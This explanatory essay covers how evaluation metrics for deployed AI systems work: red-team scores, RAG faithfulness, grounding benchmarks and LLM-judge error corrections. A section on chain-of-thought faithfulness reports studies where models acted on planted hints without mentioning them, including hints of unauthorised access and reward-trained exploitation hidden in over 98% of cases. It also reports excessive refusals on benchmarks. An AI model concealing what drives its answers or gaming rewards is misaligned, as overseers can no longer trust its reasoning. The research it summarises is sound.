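# What Evaluation Metrics for Deployed AI Systems Measure and How to Report Them

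## What stands between a test score and a claim about a deployed system?

In an evaluation of an AI system, someone runs the system on a set of inputs, scores the outputs and interprets the scores, usually to inform a decision. An evaluation metric is the rule that turns the outputs into a number, such as the share of questions answered correctly. Developers publish many of these numbers in a model card, a document that describes a model and its intended uses, test results and limits. A system card does the same for a whole system, including the software around the model.

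In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a research post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Steed and Bergman observe that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone show that the measurement is valid. Getting from a published number to a claim such as "this product is safe" takes many choices and assumptions.

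Consider a public office that pays housing and disability benefits and has put a chat assistant on its website. Claimants type questions in several languages. The assistant searches the office's written guidance for relevant passages and composes an answer from them. The office and its assistant are invented. The assistant's documentation reports three results:

- "Faithfulness 0.94" is the share of claims in the assistant's answers that the guidance passages support.
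- "Largest gap between language groups 6 points" is the difference in score between the language group that the assistant serves best and the one it serves worst.
- "0 failures on 300 red-team prompts" comes from red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find out how it misbehaves. Testers wrote 300 hostile prompts in advance, sent them to the assistant and counted the harmful answers.

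The director of the office has to decide, partly on the strength of these lines, whether the assistant stays on the website.

### The model and the system

The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. The system is what users interact with, which is the model together with its prompts, filters, tools and data sources. The benefits assistant is a system made up of a model that the office rents from a developer, standing instructions that the office wrote (the system prompt), a search function over the guidance, and a filter that blocks certain answers. The office can get different behaviour from the same model by changing any of the other three parts.

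A developer tests "the model" and a deployer uses "the model", and Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that people take the shared label as proof that the two objects are the same. Suppose the developer ran the 300 prompts against the bare model. The score of zero then applies to something that no claimant will use. The office's filter may make the assistant safer than the bare model, but the search function may make it less safe, for instance if the guidance folder also holds internal notes on how investigators detect fraud.

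Smaller differences between the tested and deployed systems matter too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance post from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to report the system's version and any settings or prompts that could affect the result. Hosting companies may also serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, because they limit the length of its input or store its weights at lower precision, according to *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

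### How 300 answers become a zero

The third result, the zero, is a convenient example to follow from start to finish. The International Network advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before they decide what to measure. Its advice is for automated capability tests and excludes red-teaming, but the order makes sense here too. The office is testing to find out whether it can expose the public to the assistant.

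The construct comes next. It is the property the metric is supposed to measure, in this case safety, which nobody can observe directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from political science for measuring such properties. They separate the background concept, which is everything people understand by a word, from the systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the word to things an observer can find in the outputs. For a benefits assistant, the background concept of safety covers help with fraud, leaks of personal data, insults to claimants, and a wrong deadline that costs a family its rent. Suppose the testers decide that an answer fails if it helps the user submit a false claim or discloses another person's data. They could apply that definition, but it would not count the wrong deadline as a failure.

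Wallach and colleagues want this definition written down before anyone builds the test, so that people other than engineers can argue with it. At this stage, a caseworker or a claimants' association could object to the missing deadline. Few outsiders will find the definition once it exists only as instructions inside a scoring program. Even a precise definition can have nothing to do with safety. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper on red-team scores, describes a hypothetical test that counts an answer as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus".

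The testers then pick the test items, in this case 300 prompts. These represent some larger population of prompts, which depends on how the testers chose them. Prompts from public attack collections represent known attacks, while prompts from the office's chat logs represent what people actually type into the assistant, most of which is probably clumsier than the known attacks. If the testers wrote down whatever came to mind, they had no sampling design, and it is hard to say what population the 300 prompts represent.

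The testers then run the prompts through one configuration of the system, with one system prompt, one version of the guidance, one limit on answer length and one temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the wording. A judge, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model, marks each answer as a pass or a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the true criterion, which we can think of as an expert's ruling on whether the answer breaks the stated policy. Testers rarely have such a ruling for every answer, so they use the judge's marks instead, and the zero means only that the judge flagged nothing.

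The last step is aggregation, which turns the verdicts into one figure. The testers might have sent each prompt once, or they might have sent it ten times and recorded a failure if any answer was harmful. The second test is harder to pass, because an assistant whose answers vary randomly can refuse nine times and comply on the tenth. Both procedures can produce the result "0 failures on 300 red-team prompts", and a reader cannot tell from that line which one the testers followed.

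### The estimate and the estimand

Statisticians call a test score an estimate, and they call the exact quantity it estimates, in a defined population, the estimand. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a 2026 publication on the statistics of AI tests, illustrates the difference with accuracy scores. A system's share of correct answers on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) can estimate its accuracy on those exact questions or its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. These two quantities may differ, and evaluators have to calculate the uncertainty around them in different ways.

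Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapt a template for estimands from international guidelines on clinical trials. An estimand in their sense needs four components, and the benefits office could fill them in as follows:

- the metric: whether an experienced caseworker, applying the office's policy, would call the answer harmful;
- the population: every request for help with fraud, or for someone else's data, that reaches the assistant in the coming year;
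- the rule for acquiring data: how testers collect and label such requests, and what they do when the assistant times out and gives no answer;
- the aggregation: the share of requests that get a harmful answer when the user sends each one once.

The published zero is clearly far from this. The judge may have been a program, the testers supplied the prompts, and the documentation doesn't cover time-outs. Binette and Reiter complain that evaluations too often report a score on a dataset without stating what the score is meant to estimate. Anyone who wants to use the score then has to guess, and people with different interests will guess differently.

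### Descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims

Chouldechova and colleagues sort claims based on such scores into three kinds, using a hypothetical medical trial as their model. Doctors randomly assign patients to a new treatment or to standard care. After three years, 65% of patients on the new treatment have survived, compared with 40% of those on standard care. Reporting those percentages is a descriptive claim, which concerns only the patients in the trial. Saying that patients in general would survive longer on the new treatment is an inferential claim, which extends the result from the people studied to a population. Calling the new treatment superior is an evaluative claim, which also requires judging that three-year survival is a good enough indicator of superiority, given side effects and perhaps cost and access.

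Chouldechova and colleagues then alter the trial so that it compares survival after two years on the new treatment with survival after three years on standard care. The comparison would be invalid because patients on standard care had an extra year in which to die. A larger trial would not fix this, since it would only estimate more precisely two quantities that shouldn't be compared. The trial lacks what they call conceptual coherence, which requires the estimands to be comparable for a comparison of the estimates to be meaningful. They write that no competent medical study would make this mistake, but that its equivalent is common in AI red-teaming.

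The benefits office could easily mistake an easier test for a safer assistant. Suppose last year's assistant failed on 12 of 300 prompts, with ten attempts at each, and this year's failed on none of the same prompts, with one attempt at each. The first figure counts prompts that produced a failure at least once in ten attempts, while the second counts prompts that produced one on a single attempt. The new assistant may be safer, but the easier test could also explain the drop.

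The first claim about the assistant, "0 of 300 failed", is descriptive. It holds if the testers kept proper records and the reader remembers whose verdicts they were. The second, "Under 1% of such requests fail", is inferential. Whether 300 prompts are enough to support that percentage is a statistical question, answered with a confidence interval, a range of plausible values around a score. The word "such" raises a separate problem. Reynolds connects it to a puzzle of the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who noticed that any set of observations fits several rival generalisations equally well. The 300 refusals fit both "refuses to help with fraud" and "refuses requests worded like well-known attacks", but only the first description implies that the assistant will refuse when a claimant asks politely how to leave a partner's income off the form. Testing more prompts from the same template may not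 show which description is right.

"The system is safe" is an evaluative claim. It depends on the inference and on whether the testers' definition of failure covers the harms that matter in a benefits office. An assistant that refused every request, including honest questions about rent support, would also have zero failures on this test.

### Construct validity, external validity and reliability

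Measurement theory, which grew up in psychology, education and political science, has names for the ways in which such an argument can go wrong.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. If most of the 300 red-team prompts are requests for weapons recipes or malicious code, the test measures how the assistant handles such requests. It has low construct validity as a test of safe benefits advice, however carefully the testers ran it.

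External validity is the degree to which a test result holds in real use. The 6-point gap between language groups may have been measured on questions that professional translators put into tidy prose. Claimants write on their phones, misspell the names of forms and switch languages mid-sentence. The gap in real use could be wider or narrower than 6 points, and the test alone cannot show which.

Reliability is how consistent a measurement's results are when it is repeated. If the office's faithfulness test gives 0.94 on Monday and 0.88 on Thursday with nothing changed, the test is not very reliable. Some variation is normal with language models. The International Network notes that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

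A reliable test can still be invalid, since it may return the same wrong answer every time. The two problems also have different remedies. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), on tests for bias in language technology, explains that an invalid measure may still work well for some other property, while researchers with an unreliable measure may be able to keep their concept and need only a better way to observe it. Adding test items helps reduce the effect of random variation, but it doesn't fix a definition that leaves out wrong deadlines.

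Most writers on the subject now treat validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its score is reasonable evidence that it can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, but weak evidence of human-level mathematical reasoning, which is much further from what was measured. They ask for stronger evidence as that distance grows, so an imperfect test can still support a modest claim.

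*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes a harsher view. It argues that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading because they lack evidence of construct validity, and cites a review in which more than half of the benchmarks relied on contested definitions or had none. For the benefits office, the more lenient position seems more useful. The 300 prompts are a decent way to detect faults, since if next month's update fails 20 of them, something has broken. The harsher view fits when the documentation uses the same 300 prompts to support an unqualified claim that the system is "safe".

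### Who can supply the missing evidence

Deployers often have more than one study, but Reynolds argues that they cannot automatically combine the results, since two inferences can each have good support while the inference that runs through both has none. Suppose the developer tested the bare model on the 300 prompts, and the office then ran a pilot in which caseworkers read every answer before it went out. Almost nothing harmful reached a claimant in the pilot. Both studies may be sound, but the public launch has no caseworkers, and the pilot never measured what the assistant would have done without them. The developer's test did not measure this either, because the developer tested the model without the office's prompt, filter or documents.

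No single party has all the evidence needed to connect a test score to a claim about a deployed system. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that providers supply evidence of capabilities and known limitations, and that deployers justify using that evidence in their own setting. This is sensible in principle, but deployers may struggle to do their part. According to *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), many organisations that adopt AI have no evaluation staff and rely on ready-made tools, which seldom address the questions those organisations care about most. The benefits office, for example, has the chat logs and knows which mistakes hurt claimants, but it may have nobody who can use that information to build a test.

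## What does a faithfulness score measure?

The benefits assistant looks up passages of guidance before it answers, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Developers use RAG to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up.

In the assistant's documentation, "faithfulness 0.94" means that the passages support 94% of the claims in its answers. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) defines faithfulness more broadly, as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", although the two differ whenever the source is wrong. Readers therefore have to find out which procedure produced the 0.94.

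### From an answer to a fraction

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used procedure. A language model receives the question and the answer, and rewrites each sentence of the answer as one or more short statements. In a second prompt, the model receives the retrieved text and the statements, and gives a brief explanation and a yes or no on whether the text supports each statement. The faithfulness score is the fraction of statements marked as supported. The procedure needs no reference answer written by a person, so the benefits office could run it on claimants' real questions.

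The score depends on how the first step splits the answer into statements. Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, give the example of an answer stating that Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona, Spain, in 1879. Their tool splits it into three statements, one each for the country, the city and the year. If the source text places the birth in Germany in 1879, only the year is supported, and the score is 0.33. A tool that kept "Barcelona, Spain" together would find two statements and give the same answer 0.50.

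Es and colleagues checked their Ragas faithfulness score against human judgement on 50 Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT answered one question about each page twice, once with the page's introduction and once without it, and two people decided which answer was more faithful. Ragas gave the higher score to the answer they chose in 95% of the pairs. When the researchers instead asked ChatGPT to rate each answer from 0 to 10, the ratings agreed with the people in 72% of pairs. These results are good evidence that the Ragas procedure can distinguish grounded answers from ungrounded ones. They are weaker evidence that a score of 0.94 means 94% of an answer's claims have support, because nobody counted the claims by hand. The model that checks the claims also makes mistakes, which can raise or lower the score.

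### Five claims about an appeal

Suppose the office has refused someone's rent benefit and she asks the assistant how to appeal. The search function returns two passages from last year's rulebook, and the assistant's answer makes five claims.

| Claim in the answer | Do the passages support it? | Is it true today? |
|---|---|---|
| You can appeal against a refusal | Yes | Yes |
| You must appeal in writing | Yes | Yes |
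| You have 60 days from the date of the letter | Yes | No, the limit is now 30 days |
| An appeal costs nothing | Yes | Yes |
| You can send the appeal by email | No | Yes |

The passages support four of the answer's five claims, so the answer scores 0.8. Four of the five claims are also true, but not the same four. Suppose the developer tells the assistant to leave out anything that the passages don't contain. The assistant drops the line about email, so the claimant loses a correct piece of advice. The faithfulness score rises to 1.0, while the share of true claims falls from 80% to 75%.

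An answer can be faithful to a retrieved text that is incorrect, as the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out. Human raters may also miss the error if they judge answers only against the text. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) asked people to compare answers with reference answers, some of them out of date, and to treat the references as true whatever else they knew. That instruction is sensible for measuring agreement with a source, but a caseworker who followed it would have to accept the 60-day deadline.

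The formula also gives every claim the same weight, so a fabricated deadline and a fabricated email address would each lower the score by the same amount. A claimant misled about email might only have to buy a stamp, but one who trusts the 60-day limit and writes on day 45 loses her right to appeal.

The formula doesn't count claims that the answer should have made but didn't. Suppose the rulebook adds that the office keeps paying rent during an appeal if the claimant asks within a week. The assistant leaves this out, the claimant falls into arrears, and the score stays at 0.8. Ispas and colleagues describe faithfulness as a form of precision, the share of the answer's claims that are supported. Measuring completeness requires recall, the share of the claims needed for a good answer that the assistant included, so someone first has to list those claims. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025)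 uses a reference text for this. It splits both the reference and the system's text into claims, then measures how much of the needed information the system covered and whether its citations support what it wrote.

An answer can be faithful without answering the question. If the assistant replied to the question about appeals with the office's opening hours, copied correctly from the guidance, it would score 1.0. Ragas measures answer relevance separately. A language model generates a question that the answer could be responding to, and a program calculates how similar it is to the real question. The resulting scores agreed with people's judgments in 78% of pairs, well below the figure for faithfulness. Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) say in *MTRAG*, an IBM benchmark of 110 conversations with RAG systems, that the measure also suits single questions better than conversations. A follow-up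 such as "and for my sister?" makes little sense on its own, so the generated question may not resemble it even when the answer is good.

The effect of retrieval is harder to isolate, because bad retrieval can lower the score or leave it unchanged. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared several ways of searching medical literature and found faithfulness scores between 0.893 and 0.902, too close for the data to distinguish. The paper attributes this to a prompt that told the model to use only the retrieved passages and to say when the evidence was insufficient. A model that follows such a prompt stays faithful to whatever passages it receives, even if they are out of date.

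MTRAG (Katsis et al.) found the opposite effect. People wrote reference answers from relevant passages, and these answers scored 0.86 on the Ragas faithfulness measure. The same answers scored only 0.67 against passages chosen by a search engine, probably because the search had missed some of the text the writers used. If a model had written those answers, a developer might have blamed it for hallucinating.

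Katsis and colleagues also asked people which of several answers they preferred. The Ragas score tracked people's ratings of faithfulness reasonably well, but its correlation with their overall preference was almost zero (0.01). The answers compared were all fairly good, so the result might not hold for a mix of good and terrible ones. Still, it is a reason not to treat 0.94 as a general measure of quality.

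### Claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts

Before language models became the usual judges, researchers mostly used entailment models, and many still do. An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The third label, "neutral", fits the claim about email because the rulebook passages don't mention email.

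Ragas and DeepEval both report a score called faithfulness, but they treat neutral claims differently. Ragas checks whether the text supports each claim, so a neutral claim lowers the score. DeepEval, the tool used in the biomedical study, only penalizes claims that contradict the text. The answer about appeals therefore scores 0.8 under the Ragas rule and 1.0 under the DeepEval rule.

In the biomedical study, the researchers had the model answer without any retrieved passages as a control. Its faithfulness score rose to 0.978, higher than with any real search, because there was nothing for the claims to contradict. The researchers rightly treat that figure as an artefact. If the benefits office's "faithfulness 0.94" came from a tool that checks only for contradictions, the assistant could still be making up much of what it tells people, as long as it did so on subjects the passages don't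 cover.

Other classifiers score the whole text without splitting it into claims. The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, from the software company Vectara, takes a source and an output and returns a score between 0 and 1. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* records that Vectara recommends 0.5 as the threshold for calling a text consistent. A score of 0.9 is the model's estimate that the text as a whole is consistent with the source. It does not mean that 90% of the claims have support.

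### Three averages from the same two answers

Es and colleagues define their score for a single answer. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine results across answers into one figure for a whole test.

Suppose a test has two answers. One makes a single claim, which the passages support, and the other makes nine claims, six of which the passages support. The answers score 1.00 and 0.67, so their mean score is 0.83. Pooling the claims gives 7 supported out of 10, or 0.70. The share of answers in which every claim is supported is 1 out of 2, or 50%.

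Each figure estimates something different. The mean of 0.83 weights answers equally, so a one-line reply counts as much as a page of advice. The pooled 0.70 estimates the chance that a claim picked at random has support, and long answers dominate it. The 50% estimates how often a claimant gets an answer with no unsupported claims. An office worried about people acting on bad advice would probably want the 50% figure, because a claimant reads the whole answer and cannot tell which claim to distrust.

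The choice matters even when all answers are equally long. Suppose the office tested 300 answers of four claims each, and the mean and the pooled share were both 0.94. Then 72 of the 1,200 claims lack support. If each is in a different answer, 72 answers (24%) contain an unsupported claim. If they are all in answers with no supported claims, only 18 answers (6%) are affected. The office would handle these two cases differently, because the first suggests that the model habitually adds a detail of its own, while the second suggests that something goes badly wrong on a few topics, perhaps because the search finds nothing useful there.

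### What grounding benchmarks report

A grounding benchmark tests how well models keep to a document they have been given. FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, is a current example. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only that document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes the benchmark's second version, in which two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each response. A response fails if even one claim that needs support lacks it. The score is the percentage of responses that pass, averaged over the two judges.

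Passing an answer only if every claim in it is supported is much stricter than averaging over claims. If each claim had a 94% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims would pass only 54% of the time. Unsupported claims tend to cluster in practice, which would raise that percentage, but the difference in scoring explains how a product can advertise a faithfulness score of 0.94 while the best models score in the seventies on a benchmark that grades whole answers.

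The table gives December 2025 results for the top eight models in the overall ranking. It also gives their accuracy on FACTS Parametric, a companion test in which models answer short factual questions from memory.

| Model | Keeps to the document (%) | Answers correctly from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
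| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Most of the grounding scores in *The FACTS Leaderboard* have margins of error of about 2 points, so the order of the three models near 70% means little. Gemini 2.5 Flash keeps to the document about twice as often as o3, but o3 answers far more questions correctly from memory. The memory test uses questions that five other models all got wrong, so its percentages are lower than they would be on ordinary questions. Even so, a model can clearly be better at one of these tasks and worse at the other. For an office whose rules change every year, keeping to the document matters more, provided that the office keeps its documents up to date.

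Scores from different versions of a benchmark can't be compared directly. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first version of FACTS Grounding with 83.6%. The second version uses the same prompts but new judges and judging instructions, so later models' lower scores don't show that models have got worse.

Vectara runs another well-known leaderboard, on which models summarise more than 7,700 articles and the company's own classifier checks each summary for hallucinations. When the current version launched, shortly after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, with hallucinations in 3.3% of its summaries. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Vectara sells both the classifier and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it benefits if the problem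 looks serious, and it does not let outsiders inspect the articles.

Gemini 3 Pro fails on 31% of responses in FACTS and 13.6% in Vectara's benchmark, but the two benchmarks use different tasks, judges and rules. Vectara caps summaries at a fifth of the article's length, which gives the model fewer chances to make an error, and FACTS also counts accurate but unhelpful responses as failures.

### Short answers and "I don't know"

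The FACTS judges also decide whether a response addresses the request, and they count it as inaccurate if it doesn't. Otherwise, a model could raise its score by writing very little. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. That reply would agree with the company's report but be useless to the user.

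Refusals cause a similar problem. Vectara excludes them from a model's hallucination rate, so a model can lower its rate by declining difficult articles. For this reason, Vectara publishes the share of articles each model agreed to summarise alongside the rate. Excluding refusals can also change which model ranks higher. On FACTS Parametric, GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions and answered 49.6% of the rest correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 5.1% and answered 32.3% of the rest correctly. GPT-5 mini scores higher when refusals are excluded, but over all the questions it answered only 16.0% correctly, compared with 30.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

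A claim-level score doesn't handle "I don't know" well. If the tool finds no claims in the reply, the formula divides zero by zero. If it extracts a claim such as "the guidance does not cover this", the judge may find no passage that says so and mark the claim as unsupported, which would give an honest reply a score of 0.

MTRAG deals with this by checking two things before it applies any faithfulness score. People have labelled each question according to whether the available documents can answer it, and a language model determines whether the reply amounts to "I don't know", which it gets right over 97% of the time. If the documents contain at least part of the answer, "I don't know" scores 0. If they contain nothing relevant, "I don't know" scores 1 and any attempt at an answer scores 0. The ordinary faithfulness score applies only when the system attempts a question the documents can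 at least partly answer.

For example, suppose the guidance contains answers to 80 of 100 questions. One assistant answers 60 of these with an average faithfulness of 0.95 and says "I don't know" to the remaining 40 of the 100. Another answers all 80 with an average of 0.93 and declines the other 20. Without refusals, the first assistant scores higher, 0.95 to 0.93. Under the MTRAG rule, the first scores 0.77 and the second scores 0.94.

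Something similar happened in the benchmark. Two of the smaller Llama 3.1 models did relatively well on questions without an answer, which Katsis and colleagues attribute to the models saying "I don't know" too often. When given the right passages, the smallest one correctly chose between answering and declining in 71% of cases, compared with 89% for GPT-4o.

The rule requires someone to read the guidance and decide which questions it can answer, which is the human work that Ragas was designed to avoid. The final average also mixes in credit for declining, so it is no longer a share of supported claims and is not comparable with an ordinary Ragas score. For the benefits office, the simplest solution may be to report three things separately: how faithful the attempted answers are, how often the assistant declines a question that the guidance covers, and how often it attempts one that the guidance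 does not cover.

### Faithfulness of a model's reasoning

Researchers also use "faithfulness" to describe a model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps that many models write out before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. An assistant could give a claimant five claims that its source documents support and still misdescribe its reasoning.

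This matters if the office reads the reasoning to find out why the assistant told someone she wasn't eligible. The reason given in the log might be the savings limit when the answer actually depended on something else in her message, such as her own guess that she would be refused.

A model's explanation isn't enough to tell what caused its answer, so researchers add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models solved multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A" on the next question, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

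Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger version in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. In the cases where the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those 40, the score is 25%. The researchers also corrected for answers that would have changed by chance.

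Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Some hints included a statement that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. Claude acknowledged these in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%, so both models usually failed to mention what an overseer would most want to know. Training a model to get more answers right increased the share of hints it acknowledged at first, but the share levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

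In a further experiment, models received rewards for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. They learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These scores are poor, but they cover only influences that the researchers planted, and only cases in which the hint changed the answer. They don't mean that 75% of Claude's explanations are false. A model that mentions the hint may still misdescribe everything else, and a model that omits it may have learned to hide such influences or may have no trace of the hint's effect in its reasoning.

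The hints were also very easy to use. A model can copy an option that a professor recommends without any intermediate steps, so the hint can affect the answer without appearing in the written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used more complicated clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through a clue to use it, the reasoning nearly always showed this. The benefits office could therefore trust a written calculation of someone's entitlement somewhat more than an explanation of a simple yes or no.

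In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested models that alternate between reasoning and searching, a setting closer to the benefits assistant. They used a language model to judge whether the reasoning after each search properly used the search results. On a set of questions that require several facts, the best model tested passed 58.6% of the time. Correct answers did not guarantee proper use of the evidence. On a set of simpler questions, two models had similar accuracy (48.0% and 46.8%), but one used the retrieved evidence properly in 68.5% of cases and the other in 25.5%.

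Zhou and colleagues also checked in two ways whether the final answer followed from the preceding reasoning. One check looked for the answer's words in the reasoning, and the other used an entailment model. For the same system on the same questions, the first gave 0.808 and the second 0.583. Like Ragas, their checks compare one piece of text with another. They can catch reasoning that ignores the evidence, but even reasoning that fits both the evidence and the answer may have played no part in producing the answer.

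To find out whether it did, someone has to change something and see whether the answer changes. The office could run a simple test by editing the retrieved passage so that the deadline for appeals reads 30 days instead of 60. If the assistant still answers 60 days, the deadline didn't come from the passage, even if the reasoning cites it.

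## How much do errors by automated judges distort the scores?

The 0.94 and the zero in the benefits assistant's documentation are both calculated from a judge's verdicts, and the judge is now usually a language model. The developer writes a prompt containing the text to judge, the rule to apply and the permitted replies, and a program counts the replies. For example, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, gave GPT-4o one sentence of an answer and the passage it cited, and required it to reply "full support", "partial support" or "no support", with no explanation.

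Automated judges are useful because they can grade far more answers than people can and they apply the same criteria to every system, which are the advantages the International Network lists. Malin and colleagues reviewed faithfulness metrics and found that language models commonly agree with human ratings better than any other automatic method. But even the best automatic method can be wrong often enough to move a score by several points.

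To find out how often a judge is wrong, people label a sample of outputs without seeing its verdicts. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio models refuse harmful requests, reports such a check on 500 outputs.

| | Judge says safe | Judge says unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People say safe | 271 | 43 |
| People say unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge's labels matched people's on 454 of the 500 outputs, or 91%. It caught 183 of 186 unsafe outputs, a true-positive rate of 98%, but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 14%. As a result, it labeled 45% of the outputs unsafe, while people labeled 37% unsafe. In all 43 false alarms, the model had clearly refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous. A benefits assistant that declined to help with a false claim and then explained the penalties for fraud might fail its test for the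 same reason.

### Correcting the 0.94

If we know the two error rates, we can calculate what score the judge will produce on average:

observed rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

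For a faithfulness score, a "positive" is a claim that the judge accepts as supported. Suppose the office's judge accepts 98% of supported claims and 60% of unsupported ones. Correcting the score of 0.94 for these errors gives (0.94 − 0.60) ÷ (0.98 − 0.60), or about 0.895. About 126 of the 1,200 claims in the earlier example would lack support, rather than 72.

With this judge, an assistant that invented everything would still score 0.60, and a perfect one would score 0.98. Measured scores therefore span only 38 points, so a real improvement of 10 points raises the measured score by less than 4. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low true scores and understates high ones. The office's judge overstates true scores below about 0.97 and understates those above it.

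This judge's verdicts are right for 92% of the claims, but a judge that accepted every claim would be right for 89.5%. For this reason, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

### When failures are rare

False positives distort a score most when the event being counted is rare, as harmful answers should be. Here, a false positive is a harmless answer that the judge flags as harmful. Suppose the judge flags 80% of harmful answers and 2% of harmless ones, and an update to the assistant cuts the true rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.1%. The table shows the judge's expected results for 10,000 answers before and after the update.

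| True rate | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 2.8% |
| 0.1% | 8 of 10 | 200 of 9,990 | 2.1% |

After the update, harmful answers are a tenth as common as before, but the score has fallen by only a quarter. Almost all the answers the judge now flags are harmless.

The formula is accurate only if the office knows the false-positive rate almost exactly. If the rate were 1.9% instead of 2%, the corrected figure after the update would be 0.23%, more than twice the 0.1% the office would calculate. To measure the rate to within a tenth of a point, people would have to label roughly 75,000 harmless answers. It would take much less work for caseworkers to read the 208 flagged answers and discard the false alarms. That leaves 8 confirmed failures, and dividing by the true-positive rate of 80% gives an estimate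 of 10. The office would still need a separate set of answers known to be harmful to measure that 80%.

The same arithmetic makes the zero on 300 prompts look a little odd. A judge that flags 2% of harmless answers should flag about six in 300 even if all the answers were harmless, and it has only about a 0.2% chance of flagging none. The judge that gave the published zero probably has a much lower false alarm rate. It may be very accurate, or it may rarely flag anything, in which case it would miss real failures too.

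### Equal accuracy, different scores

Judge error doesn't always cancel out when the same judge scores two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems each give a harmful answer to half of the prompts, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. The table applies the error rates implied by these figures to 100 answers from each system.

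| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged, of 50 | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless answers flagged, of 50 | 8 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts, of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Observed rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Suppose an automated judge makes 20 mistakes on each of two equally vulnerable systems. On the first, most of the mistakes are harmful answers that it missed, which lower the score. On the second, most are false alarms, which raise it. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second system is more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm, but seldom made that mistake with other models.

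Judge errors can also create a gap in scores between groups of users. Suppose the assistant serves two language groups equally well, with 89.5% of claims supported in each, but the judge accepts 98% of supported claims in one language and 91% in the other. The documented scores would then differ by 6 points.

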